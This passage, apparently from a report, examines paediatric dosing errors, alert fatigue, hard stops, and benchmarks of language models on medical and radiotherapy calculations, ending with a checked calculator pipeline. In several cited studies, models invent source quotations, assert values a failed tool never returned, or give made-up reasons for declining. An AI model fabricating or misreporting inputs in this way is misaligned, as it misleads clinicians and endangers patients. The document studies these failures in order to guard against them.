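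Both ends of the second range come from studies by Wong and colleagues in intensive care units in 2016 and 2017. In one, doctors overrode 93 of every 100 dose warnings, and about 10 of these overrides were inappropriate. In the other, they overrode 97, of which about 54 were inappropriate. The doctors worked in similar units in the same months, so the gap probably has more to do with which warnings the researchers included and how they judged them than with differences in how tired of warnings the doctors were. Both studies also linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries from drugs. None of the review's dose figures comes from a hospital that it lists as a children's hospital, so the rates may be different at children's hospitals.

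*The Effects of Medication Alerts on Prescriber Response in a Pediatric Hospital* (Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues, 2017) later tested directly whether prescribers at the Cincinnati hospital respond less when they see more warnings. It covered two years of records, in which 4,575 prescribers wrote 3.8 million orders and saw 562,799 warnings. Almost half of the warnings were about doses. Prescribers changed or cancelled the order after 12.6% of dose warnings, compared with 16.6% of drug interaction warnings and 7.0% of allergy warnings.

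The data did not show the drop in response rate that the researchers had expected on days when prescribers saw more warnings. The rate was highest, at 38%, among prescribers who saw about 49 warnings in a day. For dose warnings alone, it peaked at 19%, at about 22 a day. Junior doctors responded at a fairly constant rate throughout their training, but the rate would have fallen if fatigue had built up over months.

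This is weak evidence against fatigue, because prescribers who see many warnings differ from those who see few. Cancer specialists, for example, often order doses above the hospital's general limits, and the researchers could not separate the specialties. Doctors might also lose patience within their first few days, which a trend over several years would not show. A prescriber who cancelled one order after seeing several warnings at once counted as having responded to all of them, although two-thirds of ordering sessions contained only one order. Time pressure also seems to matter, because prescribers responded least at seven in the morning, and the researchers note that doctors write many of their orders on morning rounds.

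Repetition may do more harm than the total number of warnings. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that only 3% to 5% of infusions for newborns set off a dose warning when they started, a much smaller burden than the 12 to 16 alarms an hour that nurses hear from patient monitors. But about 17% of infusions produced large numbers of warnings, and one drug in one baby could set off the same warning repeatedly. A nurse who has correctly dismissed that warning several times could easily miss a real error the next time it appears.

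The results from Phoenix also suggest that whether prescribers heed warnings depends more on how relevant the warnings are than on how many there are. Warnings there became about eleven times as frequent, yet prescribers ignored a smaller share of them. Balasuriya and colleagues describe the old warnings as often clinically irrelevant.

### The San Francisco overdose

A 2013 case shows what can happen when a correct warning looks like all the others. A 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was in the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, for a routine colonoscopy. He was due to take one tablet of the antibiotic Septra (trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole).

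The prescribing software defaulted to milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kg. The doctor did not notice this and entered 160, thinking the unit was milligrams. Each tablet contained 160 mg of trimethoprim, one of the drug's two ingredients, so the order came to one tablet for every kilogram the boy weighed, or 38.5 tablets.

The software warned the doctor of an overdose. According to EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, she was busy with other sick children, assumed this was another irrelevant warning and clicked past it. The software then warned the pharmacist, who did the same. A robot in the pharmacy packed the tablets, and no pharmacist checked its work. The nurse had only given this antibiotic as a liquid or into a vein, so she did not know how many tablets were normal.

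The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the boy swallowed all the pills, which filled half a cup, and that hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived. The nurse later told Robert Wachter, a doctor at the hospital who wrote a book about the case, that she had thought he was a good kid for taking all those pills.

In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter blames the number of warnings. The hospital's doctors received 30,000 a month and its pharmacists 160,000. That explanation fits what the doctor said she was thinking, though a single case cannot show how often people dismiss correct warnings for this reason. The dose-range check itself worked and found the error twice, but both times a person could dismiss the warning.

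The hospital could have made the software refuse such a dose, but it had decided against maximum limits. Many of its patients had rare diseases or were taking part in research, and their doctors often had good reasons to exceed the published dose. Managers also expected hard stops to prompt many angry phone calls to the pharmacy. These are good reasons not to block a dose that is 20% too high, but much weaker reasons to accept one that is 39 times too high, because very few patients could need it.

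A hospital can therefore set the two kinds of stop at different distances from the normal range. For the 12 kg child, the software might warn above 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram and refuse anything above 60. An order for 200 mg would bring only a warning, and an order for 1,800 mg would be impossible to enter without someone else's help. Vinay Vaidya, who helped design the Phoenix system, defends its hard stops in Healthcare Innovation's *EHR Solution for Pediatric Dose Range Checking*. He accepts that misused hard stops can bring a system down, but argues that they are very powerful if hospitals use them sparingly, base them on data and get the staff's agreement first.

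### Reducing the number of warnings

At Nationwide, about 546 of the 1,935 flagged orders were for doses within the standard reference range. Correcting the limits that caused these warnings would have removed 28% of the flagged orders while still catching all 155 real errors, and would have raised the share of correct warnings from 8.0% to 11.2%. That share is still low because most of the false alarms came from doses that were outside the range but justified. To remove those, the software would need to know why the child was taking the drug.

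Warnings that a drug has no established dose are another candidate for removal. Lau, Mollenkopf and colleagues found in *Evaluation of medication dose alerts in pediatric inpatients* that these warnings had no effect on what prescribers did, and that low-dose warnings were less useful to prescribers than high-dose ones. Removing low-dose warnings would be riskier, because they can catch tenfold underdoses.

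Hospitals can also write their own limits for the drugs they use most. At Nationwide, 19.7% of the orders flagged by the hospital's own limits deserved a warning, compared with 12.8% of those flagged by the supplier's. The customised limits also raised the detection rate from 54.1% to 60.3%, and for underdoses from 49.6% to 60.3%. Better limits can therefore make warnings more relevant and catch more errors, whereas loosening the limits would reduce irrelevant warnings but miss more errors. Writing customised limits takes a lot of work, though, and Kirkendall reports that Cincinnati still had too many irrelevant warnings after spending many hours on its own rules.

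Another option is to show a warning only to the people most likely to use it. Cincinnati hides low-risk interaction and duplicate-drug warnings from some prescribers but shows all of them to pharmacists. This interrupts doctors less, but it shifts much of the work of reviewing warnings to the pharmacy. The San Francisco pharmacist was already receiving far more warnings than the doctor.

Wachter proposes removing any warning that people dismiss every time. Some researchers have trained machine-learning systems to predict which warnings doctors will dismiss, so that those can be hidden. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a review of such systems, includes only one study that focused on finding better dose limits. Predicting dismissals is a risky way to choose which warnings to remove, because doctors also dismiss correct ones. At Nationwide, doctors had overridden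 the warnings on all 155 flagged errors, and a system trained only on those responses would have learned to hide those warnings.

There is little evidence on whether errors rise when a hospital cuts its warnings. Most research on warnings studied those already in use, and Dexheimer and colleagues measured how prescribers responded but did not check whether the doses were right. Michael Boland of the Wilmer Eye Institute told EyeWorld that his institute had kept warnings to a minimum for more than ten years, and that he could not recall a report of alert fatigue harming a patient there. But one would expect fewer warnings to reduce alert fatigue, so his account does not show whether more errors went uncaught. To find that out, a hospital would have to review a sample of all its orders before and after the cut, as the researchers in Sydney did for their prescribing software.

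## The case for relying on a more accurate model

Second checks and warnings are used to catch errors after a dose has been calculated. An alternative is to make the calculation itself more accurate, so that few errors are left to catch. In the earlier illustration of 10,000 doses, the check missed ten wrong doses and raised 495 false alarms. A calculator that got only ten of the 10,000 doses wrong would protect patients just as well, without the false alarms.

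Such a check adds less as the calculator becomes more accurate, because a larger share of the check's alarms are false and staff have good reason to ignore them. A checker can also introduce errors. When Nusrat used language models as checkers, their false alarms usually came with a wrong correction, so anyone who accepted the correction would have replaced a correct number with a wrong one.

Relying on a more accurate model is reasonable if some models are accurate enough and hospitals can identify them. The evidence that some are accurate enough has become much stronger since 2024, but identifying them is harder than one would expect from high test scores.

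### Nine questions in 2024

Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, gave nine dose calculations to three models and to 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards. One was to work out how much dipyrone, a painkiller, to give a 10 kg child at 10 mg per kilogram from a liquid containing 1.25 g in 5 mL. The answer is 0.4 mL. OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version of Anthropic's Claude answered all nine questions correctly. The nurses averaged 93%, and 17% of them got the hardest question wrong. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, got three questions wrong, giving too low a dose each time.

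All three models are now out of date, and the study is mainly of historical interest. Even then, nine questions were too few to show that a model was safe for calculating doses, though they could show that it was unfit. A model that got a quarter of such questions wrong would still have a 7.5% chance of answering all nine correctly. The statistical analysis lists 356 participants, which suggests that the researchers counted many runs of each model as separate participants. Repeating the same questions can show whether a model changes its answers, but it doesn't test whether the model can do other calculations.

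The questions included the numbers needed for each calculation, so nobody had to find a child's weight in the record or decide whether the prescribed dose was sensible. The nurses answered an online survey, in some cases away from the noise and interruptions of a ward. They took 27 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of more than two hours, so some had probably left the survey open. The comparison with the models, which took 16 to 75 seconds, is therefore weak evidence about relative speed.

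### Six hundred questions in 2026

Nusrat's *MedPhysBench*, published at the end of October 2026, is a much harder test. It covers the calculations that hospital physicists do for radiotherapy, medical imaging and radiation protection. Like drug dosing, which the test doesn't cover, these calculations require choosing a formula, converting units and multiplying, and a wrong answer puts a patient at risk.

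Nusrat wrote ten programs, one for each type of calculation. Each program draws numbers from a clinically plausible range, puts them into a question and computes the answer with code that follows a professional protocol. At the hardest of three difficulty levels, the model does a complete clinical calculation by hand, such as calibrating a treatment beam, and has to supply some of the formulas and conventions itself. Another program converts the units and accepts answers within 0.5% to 2% of the correct one, depending on the type of calculation.

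The test had 600 calculation questions, 20 for each type and level. Nusrat generated them from a secret key, so the models could not have seen them in training. Twelve models took the test without a calculator or the ability to run code, with one attempt per question. The two most expensive models were given only half of the questions to save money.

| Model | All levels correct | Hardest level correct |
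|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (300 questions) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (300 questions) | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0% | 79.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7% | 73.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8% | 65.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5% | 61.5% |
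| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 12.5% |

The differences among the top four models could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 would have scored close to them if it had answered every question, since 98.5% of the answers it completed were correct. Its provider's cyber-misuse filter blocked 15 of its 300 answers, and another 11 broke off without a result. A missing answer is a nuisance on a busy ward, but it is less dangerous than a wrong number because everyone can see it is missing.

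These results are good evidence that the best models can do long technical calculations almost without error when they have all the inputs. But the results are only as reliable as the answer key. A second version of the code agreed with the first on 60,000 questions, but an AI assistant had written both from the same specification, so they would share any mistake in it. Nusrat also checked the code against published examples or tables, which were available for only four of the ten types. Outside physicists have not yet reviewed the questions.

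### Random slips and systematic omissions

Of the 2,100 answers from the top four models, the grading program marked nine wrong, and Nusrat read all nine. In four of them, the model had followed the official report on radiation shielding where the question misstated the report or left a factor unspecified. The other five were real errors. Three were wrong by a factor of ten, such as 6.828 gray instead of 0.6828 (the gray is the unit of absorbed radiation dose). Claude Opus 5.5 made the other two, omitting a correction for distance in one and using the reference temperature from a different protocol in the other.

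Three tenfold slips in 2,100 answers is one in 700, and the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from about one in 240 to one in 3,400. At one in 700, a hospital that calculated 1,000 doses a day would average more than one tenfold error a day. But all three slips occurred in the same type of calculation at the same level, which the four models answered 70 times between them, so the rate there was about one in 23. That calculation combines a very small electric charge with a very large calibration factor, which gives a model more chances to lose a power of ten than 15 × 12 does. The slips may not be purely random, since Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 made the same slip on the same question.

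Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a different kind of error. In one type of question, it had to calculate how long to run a radiotherapy beam, measured in "monitor units". The question gave the machine's output at a point slightly further from the source than the tumour. Radiation is stronger closer to the source, so a physicist has to correct for the difference in distance. Sonnet left out this correction in 19 of 20 questions, which would give the patient 3.0% to 6.5% too much radiation. In five of those answers, it wrote that no correction was necessary. When Nusrat asked the same questions with the model set to reason for longer, Sonnet got six right and left out the correction in the other 14.

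An overall score can hide an error like this because it averages many types of calculation. These questions made up one-thirtieth of the test, so getting 95% of them wrong lowered Sonnet's overall score by only about three percentage points. GPT-6 Luna had almost the same overall score but got 15 of the 20 right. A hospital choosing between the two models by overall score would see no reason to prefer either, even if this was the calculation it needed most.

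The same could happen with children's doses. Suppose a model always assumed that paracetamol liquid contained 120 mg in 5 mL. It would correctly give 7.5 mL for the 12 kg child every time, but it would give about twice the right dose for every older child whose bottle contained 250 mg in 5 mL. If a test included few older children, the model would still score well.

A systematic error can go unnoticed when the final answer is correct. On the hardest beam calibrations, GPT-6 Luna used the wrong formula for one correction in all 20 answers, and in most of them it also got a measure of beam quality wrong. The first error lowers the dose slightly and the second raises it. Luna passed seven of these questions, but in four of them it had made both errors, which offset each other.

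Running a model again would usually expose random errors, but the models tended to fail the same questions again. Nusrat repeated the test a day later with the five cheapest models, including Luna, which had failed 39 of the 600 questions (6.5%) the first time. Luna failed 20 of those 39 again (51%), compared with the 6.5% expected if its failures were random, and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 20. The other four models failed 67% to 90% of their missed questions again, though more often with a different wrong number.

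A model that misunderstands a rule puts every patient the hospital uses it for at risk, whereas a nurse who does so endangers only their own patients. Nusrat cites a radiotherapy accident involving the same kind of distance correction. Staff applied the correction by hand when the planning software had already done so, so every patient treated this way received too little radiation.

### Doses that depend on the kidneys

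Language models have done much worse at adjusting doses for patients whose kidneys work poorly. The kidneys remove many drugs from the body, so these patients often need less. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots, mostly free versions, on three such cases between July and September 2025. Two of the cases were children on continuous dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock. Six investigators asked each chatbot for an antibiotic dose and compared the answers with a consensus they had reached beforehand from the literature.

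Agreement averaged 63%, ranging from 28% for Google's Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that draws on medical literature. The investigators also gave each chatbot every case three times, and ChatGPT's highest recommended daily dose was, on average, more than five times its lowest. In one answer for a 10 kg toddler, Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg a day and described this as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. The correct conversion is 1.3 to 1.7, so this was another tenfold error. The daily dose was also less than half of what the investigators considered right.

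Some of the disagreement reflects uncertainty about the right dose. When the investigators compared the same answers from Claude with a standard drug reference instead of their own consensus, agreement fell from 69% to 28%. Three cases are also too few to rank the chatbots.

*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026) used the records of 100 older patients at a German hospital. In October 2024, the researchers asked four chatbots, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, whether each patient's medicines needed adjusting. They asked in German and English and repeated the questions eight days later, which produced 1,600 answers. Individual scores ranged from −19% to 95%. For three of the four chatbots, scores fell and potential harm rose as kidney function worsened, though only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function.

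These scores cannot be read as error rates because eight of the 21 possible points were for suitable references. A chatbot with every dose right but no references could score at most 62%. The researchers also describe the answers as highly reproducible, based on a comparison of scores from the two dates. Different answers can earn similar scores, so this finding does not necessarily contradict Hambrick and colleagues.

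The models' age probably explains part of the gap between these results and Nusrat's, but we can't tell how much because none of Nusrat's top four models were tested in either kidney study. Age can't explain everything, because the 12 models in Nusrat's test were all in use in October 2026 and their scores still ranged from 33% to 100%.

Missing inputs also limit what a more accurate model can do. In the German study, the chatbots received each patient's kidney function, drugs and doses, but not the patient's weight, the reason for each drug, how the patient took it or whether the patient was on dialysis, all of which can change the correct dose. A more accurate model can't work out a missing weight, so it should ask for it or say that it can't answer. Models differ in how readily they express uncertainty. In Hambrick's study, Claude did so in all 18 of its answers and ChatGPT in none.

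The remaining difference is whether the model knows the rule. The protocols behind Nusrat's questions usually define one correct method, but for a toddler on dialysis even specialists rely on thin evidence. Test scores therefore depend on how much of the rule the question supplies. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* makes this point about MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test in which models calculate a medical score from a patient's notes. A model that can't look up the formula has to remember it as well as apply it.

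### When the answer key is wrong

MedCalc-Bench has a more basic problem. Its developers used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each patient's notes and short programs to calculate the official answers from those facts. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) checked the answers to all 1,047 test questions.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first reviewed each official answer five times, and it flagged 279 answers (26.6%) as wrong in at least four of the five reviews. It then worked out each answer afresh five times without seeing the official one. The runs agreed closely enough to give a new answer to 887 questions, and 220 of these new answers differed from the official ones by more than 5%. Gemini classed another 66 questions as unanswerable from the notes. Together, these 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test.

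The faults varied. In one case, GPT-4 apparently mistook a haemoglobin result for albumin, a different blood protein. In another, the program counted one component of a coma score twice. A third question asked for a correction for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

Physicians then calculated answers to 50 of the most disputed questions without seeing the new or official answers. They agreed with the new answers 74% of the time and with the official ones 20% of the time. This supports the audit's main finding, but also shows that Gemini's answers were far from perfect on the hardest cases. All five runs used the same model, so they could share a misunderstanding and agree on a wrong answer. The 27.3% is therefore an estimate. Ye and colleagues think it is probably too low because it counts none of the 160 questions on which the runs disagreed.

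Errors in the answer key make good models look worse than they are. Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the official answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. If 27% of a key is wrong, even a perfect model will score about 73%. A hospital could not use such a test to tell whether a model errs once in a hundred calculations or once in a thousand.

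Developers also train models on questions like these, so a model can learn to make errors from a faulty answer key. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model. On the 50 questions that the physicians had answered, the copy trained on the official answers averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the corrected answers averaged 51.9%.

### Testing a model as hospitals test equipment

Before a radiotherapy machine treats anyone, physicists measure its beam and check the results, a process called commissioning. Nusrat recommends that departments do the same with a language model by testing it on the exact calculations it will do. For children's doses, those tests should include premature babies, both strengths of paracetamol, a 12-year-old whose weight makes the usual rule unsafe, and records with no weight, where the model should ask for it.

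How many tests a hospital needs depends on the error rate it is willing to accept. Suppose that a model gets a calculation wrong with probability *e*, independently each time. The chance that it gets *n* in a row right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that such a run leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is approximately −*e*, so *e* ≈ 3/*n*. The exact formula gives these limits:

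| Correct answers in a row | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The perfect scores in Levin's study are thus compatible with an error rate of up to 28%. GPT-6 Astra's 300 correct answers lower that limit to 1%. (Nusrat reports 1.2% because it uses a two-sided interval.) A hospital would need about 830 correct answers in a row to show that a model errs less than once in 276 doses, the rate of potentially harmful dose errors in Kaushal's study. If the model made one error, the hospital would need about 1,300 tests.

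These limits apply to the test's overall mix of questions, not to each type separately. GPT-6 Astra's 300 questions included only ten of each type and level, and a model that got all ten right could still plausibly have an error rate of up to 26% on questions of that kind. But systematic errors are much easier to find than random slips. A model that omits a correction 95% of the time would get three out of three such questions right only about once in 8,000 attempts. A hospital can therefore look for systematic errors with a few questions of every type, and for rare slips with thousands of questions in total.

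Testing GPT-6.1 Sol on 3,000 questions would cost about $14, based on the less than half a cent per question that Nusrat paid. But the hospital would have to repeat the tests whenever the provider changed the model, which may happen without much notice. All five models in Nusrat's repeat run scored 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points lower on the second day. The drop could be due to chance or to a change in how the providers were running the models.

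A more serious objection to this plan is that a hospital that can write a program to compute thousands of correct doses for its tests could use the same program to calculate patients' doses. An ordinary dose calculator is enough to work out the 12 kg child's 7.5 mL. A language model is more useful when someone has to find the weight in a long record or decide which dosing rule applies, but people usually have to work out the correct answers for those cases by hand. The physicians in Ye's audit did this for 50 questions, and a model that matched them on all 50 could still have an error rate of nearly 6%.

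## Are the model's errors in the arithmetic or in what goes into it?

Using tested code to calculate a child's dose prevents arithmetic errors such as a misplaced decimal point. The code can't correct a wrong dosing rule or a wrong value taken from the patient's record, so it gives little protection if most of the model's errors are of those kinds.

### Sorting the errors

*MedCalc-Bench* (2024), which introduced the test of the same name, divides models' mistakes into knowledge errors (a wrong formula or rule), extraction errors (wrong values taken from the notes), computation errors and everything else. It counts only the earliest error in each answer. If a model recalls the wrong formula and also multiplies wrongly, the answer counts as a knowledge error, so the count of computation errors understates how often the arithmetic was wrong.

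Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, used similar categories to sort errors on a test of 709 medical calculations. They trained Qwen2.5-32B by rewarding correct final answers. They report that knowledge errors made up most of the failures before training and fell sharply afterwards, and that extraction and calculation errors also fell, but they give no counts for any type. The model's accuracy rose from 25.4% to 40.8% on their own Chinese-language test but fell from 21.5% to 20.0% on the English MedCalc-Bench. Training may have improved its knowledge of the formulas it practised more than its ability to calculate.

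*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports counts of every error in an answer, not just the earliest. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 940 cases from a cleaned version of MedCalc-Bench. The model worked unaided, with code to do the arithmetic, with the formula looked up for it, or with both aids.

| Type of error | Unaided | Code only | Formula only | Both |
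|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Missing input | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Wrong value taken from the notes | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Clinical meaning misjudged | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Adjustment for sex, race or age | 148 | 93 | 44 | 43 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Rounding | 11 | 17 | 35 | 22 |
| Total | 2,460 | 2,322 | 1,308 | 983 |

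Having the model write code removed about four-fifths of the arithmetic errors but reduced total errors by only 6%, because arithmetic and rounding had accounted for less than a fifth of the errors and the model made more mistakes with its inputs when it had to write code. Supplying the formula cut the total by almost half. A language model classified the errors, and it agreed with medical experts between 73% and 90% of the time depending on the type of error, so the small differences in the table mean little. The large differences are consistent with a separate comparison of final answers, in which the full system got 64.7% right, compared with 53.1% without code and 25.6% without the formulas.

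A larger model showed the same pattern. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* gave Qwen2.5-32B the formula and the correct inputs for 1,100 cases. The model got 83.5% right when it did the arithmetic itself and 90.5% when it wrote a program, a gain of 7 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.5 to 14.6). When it had to recall the formula and find the inputs itself, its programs got only 44.7% right, about 46 points lower. The experiment doesn't show how much of that drop came from recalling the formula and how much from finding the inputs.

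*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to extracting values from the notes. The figure for formulas comes from a direct test, in which GLM-4.6V's score rose from 51.9% to 81.5% when the prompt included them. The figures for arithmetic and extraction are rougher because they rest on a comparison with GPT-5.2, which could also run code and search the web, and may have read the notes better.

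Extraction also looks easier on MedCalc-Bench than it would be in a hospital, because each question names the calculation and comes with a note containing the values. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models vaguely worded requests and a database of patient records to search. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, chose 67% of the right calculators, retrieved 71% of the inputs and got 34% of the results right. All the models could run Python, but most did so less than once per task on average, so giving a model a calculator does not ensure that it uses it.

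All these models are older than the best ones in Nusrat's test, which rarely made arithmetic errors even without tools. So for current models, an even larger share of the risk probably comes from the rule and the inputs. But current models still occasionally make tenfold errors, which code can easily prevent.

### A constrained pipeline for the 12 kg child

A calculator written for a specific task supplies the formula as well as the arithmetic, so it should be more useful than a general code interpreter. In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, such calculators cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based models and from 88% to 16% for Llama-based ones. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* notes that they also did better than a general code interpreter.

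A hospital could go further and have the model only read the record and fill in a form. The design below combines parts that researchers have tested separately, mostly on other medical calculations.

The 12 kg child needs the calculator for a single oral dose. The one for intravenous paracetamol would use the wrong concentration, and later steps would not necessarily reveal the mistake. In *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026), when requests were vague and called for several calculators, 883 of 1,120 errors (79%) were in finding or selecting them. When the request named the calculator, 7 of 936 errors were of this kind. The paper describes a manual review of 50 cases, but its table has more than 2,000 errors, so software presumably did much of the sorting. Having the prescriber name the calculator would therefore remove most of the model's selection errors. Prescribers could still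 click on the wrong line of a menu, as they did in Sydney.

**Copying the inputs.** The model then copies each value into its own field, with the unit and the words it came from:

| Field | Value | Unit | Words in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | paracetamol | none | "paracetamol oral suspension" |
| Amount | 15 | mg/kg per dose | "15 mg/kg/dose" |
| Weight | 12 | kg | "Wt 12 kg, today" |
| Concentration | 120 in 5 | mg in mL | "120 mg/5 mL" |

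The last column is useful only if code searches the record for those exact words and confirms that they contain the number. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that filled in such a form without opening the document, giving the right value but making up the source text. A search would have caught the invented quotation, and it would also catch a model that copied 120 mg as 12 mg.

Searching the record for the model's quotation doesn't show whether the model chose the right sentence. If the record also contains "Wt 10 kg" from last winter, the model may quote that accurately, and the child will get 6.25 mL instead of 7.5 mL. Krohn-Grimberghe lists values from the wrong hospital admission among the main errors he saw. Requiring a date with the weight lets the code reject an old one. But if the nurse recorded the wrong weight today, every field will pass these checks and the dose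 will still be wrong.

If the form has no weight, or gives a weight without a unit, the code blocks the calculation. This stops the model from guessing a weight or assuming that 26.5 with no unit means kilograms. It won't stop a weight in pounds that someone has labelled as kilograms.

How the code refuses matters. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models 1,024 tasks in which a software tool always failed to return a usable value. When the tool's reply was marked as an error, none of the models' answers was dishonest. When the reply was marked "ok" but the value was blanked out, corrupted, out of date or cut short, up to 45.3% of answers were dishonest: the models asserted a value that the reply couldn't support, or declined and invented a reason. A program that returns an empty box or a zero for a missing weight therefore risks the model making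 one up. It should return a message such as "error: no weight recorded".

**Checking units and calculating.** The code carries the units through the calculation along with the numbers:

15 mg/kg × 12 kg ÷ (120 mg / 5 mL) = 7.5 mL.

The kilograms and milligrams cancel, leaving millilitres, a unit of volume. Multiplying by the concentration instead of dividing would give 4,320 mg² per mL, which the code would reject. The code also does any unit conversions itself. When Qwen2.5 models wrote their own programs, one of the most common remaining errors was converting values that were already in the right unit.

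If the amount field includes "per dose" or "per day", this step can also catch the doctor's mistake of treating 20 mg/kg a day as a single dose. But it can't catch a wrong rule that has the right units. A 12-year-old who weighs 70 kg because of obesity would still get 1,050 mg, unless the calculator's author had allowed for such children. The code would also omit any correction its author forgot, every time it ran, just as the language model omitted the distance correction in radiotherapy.

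Mao and colleagues illustrate their trained model's skill with a patient whose blood sodium was 1,793.74 milliequivalents per litre. The model recalled the right formula, did the arithmetic correctly and reported a serum osmolality (the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood) of 3,607.4. Normal sodium is about 140, and no living patient could have a level as high as the one in the example. A program that generated random cases had produced the sodium value, and neither the model nor the software around it flagged the value as impossible.

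A hard limit on each input would prevent tenfold overdoses and most invented values. The code could accept only concentrations that the pharmacy stocks, weights that are possible at the child's age, and doses of no more than 60 mg of paracetamol per kilogram. It would still accept a weight of 10 kg for a child who weighs 12 kg, or the stronger liquid's concentration for a child who has the weaker one.

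Zhao and colleagues measured how much such checks improve accuracy. Their system checked that every input was present, of the right type, among the permitted options and in the right unit, and then compared each input with the notes. If a check failed, the model had to extract the value again. Without this stage, the share of correct scores fell from 59.5% to 53.4% on cases needing several calculators. Most of the remaining errors on those cases were in finding or selecting the calculators, which checks on the inputs can't fix.

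Code should insert the answer so that the model never retypes it. The model writes "Give [volume] by mouth", and the code replaces the bracket with 7.5 mL. This removes the copying error that Bie and colleagues saw in Gemini 2.5 Pro. *KiranaBench* (2026), in which models ran a simulated neighbourhood shop, suggests how common misreported numbers can be. The model acting as cashier had to report each day's sales, which the till had recorded. Two models were right every day, but gpt-oss was wrong on 6% of days and LFM2.5 on 27%. Some of these errors may have been in adding up the sales rather than copying the total, but inserting the till's figure would have prevented both.

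Even when the volume is correct, the rest of the message can be wrong. A model could write "every hour" after the volume, or mention a different dose in the next sentence. Code can scan the finished text and block any number that didn't come from the form or the calculator, but it would miss an instruction with no number in it, such as "double the dose if the fever persists".

### Calculators that a model writes once

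A hospital may need hundreds of calculators. One way to produce them is to have a strong model write each one once, test it, and then freeze the code so that no model can change it.

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for 55 calculators and wrote a program for each. Each program then ran on eight examples with known answers, and GPT-5.5 had up to four rounds to repair any that failed. A much smaller model then read each patient's notes and filled in the inputs. The system got 86.7% of 1,100 cases right, compared with 73.3% when GPT-5.5 wrote the programs without looking up the rules or repairing its code.

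The interpreter did all the arithmetic, but 146 answers were wrong. In 80 of them, the small model had extracted at least one input wrongly. In the other 66, the inputs were right and the fault was in the frozen program or its handling of units, dates or rounding. One of those programs, which converted doses between steroids, searched each drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone. One patient's dexamethasone dose came out as 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, 19% too low, and the same error would affect any patient converting from hydrocortisone.

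Eight random examples are too few to catch a fault like this reliably. The chance that all eight miss it is 43% if the fault affects one case in ten and 66% if it affects one in 20. Testers who can read the program can instead write one test for each drug name, age band and cut-off. A single test with hydrocortisone would have exposed the fault.

The main advantage of frozen code over a language model is that it has a finite number of branches and behaves the same way until someone edits it, so the hospital doesn't have to repeat the tests whenever a provider updates a model. Building the code also takes little compute. GPT-5.5 used about 600,000 tokens to build all 55 calculators, or roughly 11,000 each. Checking them takes more work, especially at the scale of *AgentMD*, which turned medical abstracts into more than 2,000 calculators. In a sample of 100, the programs passed 91.6% of their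 tests, which is impressive for an automatic process but far too low for dosing children.

Established code can also contain errors. Krohn-Grimberghe checked the 55 official MedCalc-Bench calculators and found more than 20 errors. Because of a misspelling, "liver_diease", one calculator gave every patient with liver disease no points for it in a score of chronic illness, without showing an error. Another used a factor of 0.13 for fentanyl patches where American guidance gives 2.4, so it would have counted a patch's opioid at about an eighteenth of its strength.

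Frozen code also goes out of date. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* raises concerns about the version, use or coefficients of 16 of the same 55 calculators, and newer guidelines have replaced four of them. A frozen calculator therefore needs a version number, a named source and a review date.

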